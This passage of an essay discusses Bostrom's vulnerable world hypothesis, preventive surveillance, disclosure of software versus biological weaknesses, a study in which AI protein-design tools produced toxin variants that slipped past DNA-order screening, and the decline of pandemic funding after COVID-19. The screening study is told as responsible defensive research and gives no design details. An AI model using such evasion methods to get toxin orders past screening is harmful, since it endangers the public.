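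In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes every physics department, the expelled students wonder what it is hiding, and some work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery. After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant police raids. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

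After the first explosion, the survivors know what happened and badly want to prevent another, but they have no good defense to invest in. Surviving and learning are therefore not enough to prevent another explosion if the problem has no affordable solution.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black one would destroy the civilization that drew it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

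The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works today. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most hated crimes. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

A weapon can fit the vulnerable world hypothesis even if it isn't very easy to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year, terrorism would be much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead release a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably end within a few years, which would leave no chance to prepare for a second attack.

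Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the penalty. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is more than 8,200 people. If the police stopped 99% of them, at least 82 would still succeed. If each used a bomb that destroyed one city, most cities would escape, but a contagious disease released by just one of them might spread everywhere.

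Persuading some would-be attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon. If the number is equally likely to fall in any of four ranges (1 to 10 people, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000), halving the number of willing attackers changes the outcome in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by 5% to 10%.

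Bostrom concludes that general protection against catastrophic attacks would require extremely effective preventive policing. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But a pandemic could start in any country that refused to take part, so the world would also need an authority able to compel every state to prevent such attacks.

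Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear danger before building such a system may leave too little time, because surveillance takes years to build and international agreements can take decades, while a blogger might turn a new laboratory result into usable instructions within days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but whoever later took power could switch it on.

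Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government might fall into the wrong hands and never lose power. That is the political form of fragile centralization, so countering cheap offense this way would give up one of the supposed benefits of cheap offense. If there is a 10% chance that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and surveillance would prevent 80% of the resulting devastation, surveillance removes 8 percentage points of risk. If it also creates a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny that is equally bad, the world is worse off. Bostrom makes no overall judgment, and any numbers here would be guesses.

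The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or hacking. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers think they make bad law. His request for data is fair, but past records can't rule out a sudden jump like the one at Hiroshima, which a chart of bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted.

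Surveillance of citizens also does not constrain the government running it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Bostrom himself suggests that stronger domestic control could worsen conflict between states.

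A gentler approach is to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones, or as soon afterwards as possible. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. For example, The Course Correct points out that it would be much harder to cause a pandemic if everyone could readily get vaccines and treatments.

### Why bodies are harder to patch

A software company can send a fix to a billion phones in a few days. Medical fixes take far longer to reach people, even when scientists find them quickly. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the genome appeared. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time in between.

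The World Health Organization estimated that, by the end of 2021, about 14.9 million more people had died during the COVID-19 pandemic than would have died in normal years. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose of a vaccine.

CEPI, an international group that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a new vaccine to 100 days. That would save a great many lives, but if cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. People would change their behavior and slow the spread, as they did in 2020, but those changes also do harm. A computer worm can spread faster than any disease, but most of the machines it infects can be wiped and restored.

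Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), asked when publishing a discovery helps defenders more than attackers. They found that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about this largely from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders. They warned that the same may not hold in other fields. Their framework asks who would have the knowledge anyway, who can use it, and how easily defenders can find a solution and spread it. Software and biology differ on nearly every point:

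| | A software flaw | A biological weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, and AI makes this likelier | Less often, because fewer people are looking |
| Who can use the information? | Anyone with a computer and a capable model | People with laboratory skills, though AI may widen the group |
| Does publishing it bring help? | Usually, from the maker or volunteers | Sometimes, but laboratories and trials are expensive |
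| Is there a good solution? | Usually a small change to the code | Sometimes none for decades |
| How fast does the solution spread? | Days for many machines, never for some | Months or years |

HIV is a good example of a problem with no quick solution. Scientists identified the virus in 1983 and still have no licensed vaccine.

These differences matter for Rescorla's condition that disclosure reduces harm only if an attacker was likely enough to find the flaw anyway. Suppose a biological weakness would cause 1,000 units of harm once public, because the defense takes so long, and another 20 before that if one attacker finds it first. Disclosure then helps only if the chance of rediscovery is above 98%. The chance is probably lower, because fewer people look for biological weaknesses than for software flaws.

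Biological attacks are at least harder to carry out than cyberattacks, because living things don't behave as consistently as copies of a program and much laboratory skill comes only with practice. AI may be reducing that barrier. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than showing that the models would help, but waiting for proof would risk an attack.

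Even people who see benefits in cheap offense make an exception for harms that cannot be repaired. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists altogether, partly by controlling access to advanced chips and models.

### The gap in DNA screening

Exposing a weakness can still help in biology. Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company, and many companies use software to check orders for genes that code for known toxins or parts of dangerous germs. In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to wonder whether AI could redesign a toxin so that the software wouldn't recognize it.

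In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI design tools to produce altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) puts the total at 76,080 versions. The researchers ran these designs through screening software from four developers and used another AI tool to predict each protein's shape, as a rough guide to whether it would still work.

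The software caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One tool flagged only about 23% of the altered proteins, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). After most of the developers had upgraded their software, the tools caught 72% on average. Comparing these figures may exaggerate the improvement, because the first is for one tool and the second is an average. More importantly, the upgraded tools caught an average of 97% of the altered proteins most likely to work, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

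The team borrowed its disclosure method from software security. It told the DNA companies, their trade consortium and government experts about the flaw in confidence, and published only after the developers had fixed their tools. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, one team member suggested that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be told the details, but that there was no reason to help people who couldn't. A separate organization now holds the sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it.

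This worked because a few developers' software checks orders for many customers. Updating it took much less effort than vaccinating a population, so in this respect the problem was more like a software flaw than a disease. The developers also acted without waiting for an attack. A DNA company executive quoted in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* put the number of people who have tried to make malicious proteins at "close to zero". The study is therefore better evidence for controlled demonstrations than for letting attacks happen.

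The protection has gaps because screening is voluntary, some suppliers skip it, and some laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on the spot. Most of the 72 proteins were toxins, which don't spread from person to person, so the study shows little about whether screening would stop a pandemic. The study was also done entirely on computers, and nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by Ticong, thinks focusing on software flaws could distract from secret government weapons programs.

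Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the patched software a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and concluded that it still works against widely used design tools. They expect it to become less effective as those tools improve, because it mostly detects resemblance to known threats. Software that instead predicts what a protein does is not ready for use. Defenders probably have some time to develop it, but nobody knows how much.

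### What lasted after COVID-19

If visible harm makes people invest in defense, COVID-19 should have done so. Everyone noticed it, unlike most security failures. It killed more than a million Americans and cost the world trillions of dollars.

Spending did rise at first. The United States put more than $10 billion into developing and buying vaccines in 2020. The European Union set up a health emergency authority in 2021 with about €6 billion for six years. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks.

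But funding fell short early on. In March 2022, while thousands were still dying each day, CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion and raised about $1.5 billion. That same month, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The Pandemic Fund awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds, roughly 8% of one year's need.

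In 2025 the US government tried to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to health departments, though courts blocked some of this. The government also canceled contracts worth up to $766 million for Moderna's vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza, and began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that was among the first ready in 2020. Congress had created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the new administration left it almost unstaffed. The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026, and the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

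Other countries were cutting too. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that all health aid to poorer countries fell from $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025. Some of that fall was to be expected, since the 2021 figure included emergency pandemic aid, but the 2025 total was also about a fifth lower than in 2024.

Some improvements have lasted, and knowledge and institutions seem to have survived better than annual budgets. Scientists know much more about making vaccines quickly, and many cities still test sewage for viruses. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement but left the hardest part, how to share dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation.

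People also drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. By September 2021, more than half of US states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. Supporters of these laws had learned that governments overreact. A deliberate attack might produce more agreement, because voters would have an enemy to blame. Still, the response to COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that a disaster would produce lasting defenses.

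### Could small attacks come first?

The best reply is that defenders may act without first suffering a disaster. If attacks become easier to carry out, unskilled people will probably try them before skilled people do, and their small attacks might frighten governments into preparing for a large one.

A small attack has once prompted more investment in defense than warnings from many experts had. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. Within a few years, the United States had enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. It raised civilian spending on biodefense from well under $1 billion a year to several billion, and it created an agency that later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines.

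But the FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory. He died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the new spending also gave more people the kind of access that had made the attack possible.

A small attack must also be recognized as an attack before it can prompt investment in defenses. Clumsy biological attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed or be mistaken for ordinary illness. In 1984, members of a religious cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and learned otherwise only when the cult's leader accused his own followers a year later. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building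 in Tokyo. The spray harmed nobody, and neighbors complained only about the smell. Neither attack led to much investment at the time.

Small attacks also have to stay small for long enough. Suppose defenders begin to prepare after the first attack and need five years. If there are r attacks a year on average, and each has an independent chance q of being catastrophic, the chance that the defenses arrive before a catastrophe is

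(1 − q) × e^(−5 × r × q).

| Attacks a year | Chance that each is catastrophic | Chance that defenses arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 94% |
| 10 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.6% |

If cheap offense raises the number of attacks tenfold and changes nothing else, the chance that defenses arrive in time falls from 94% to 60%. The reply works only if nearly all of the added attacks are small, as in the third row, or if defenders can prepare much faster. A bigger software attack usually takes more work because the attacker has to get into more networks, though WannaCry spread by itself. Diseases also spread by themselves, so the size of a biological attack may depend more on the germ than on the attacker's effort.

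The defense must also work against the larger attack. Antibiotics stockpiled for anthrax would do nothing against a new virus. Better ventilation, protective masks and early detection would help against many airborne diseases, including natural ones, and can be funded before any attack.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the defense. After 2001 the United States bought a newer smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. When mpox began to spread in May 2022, more than 20 million doses had expired, and the national stockpile had about 2,400 ready to use.
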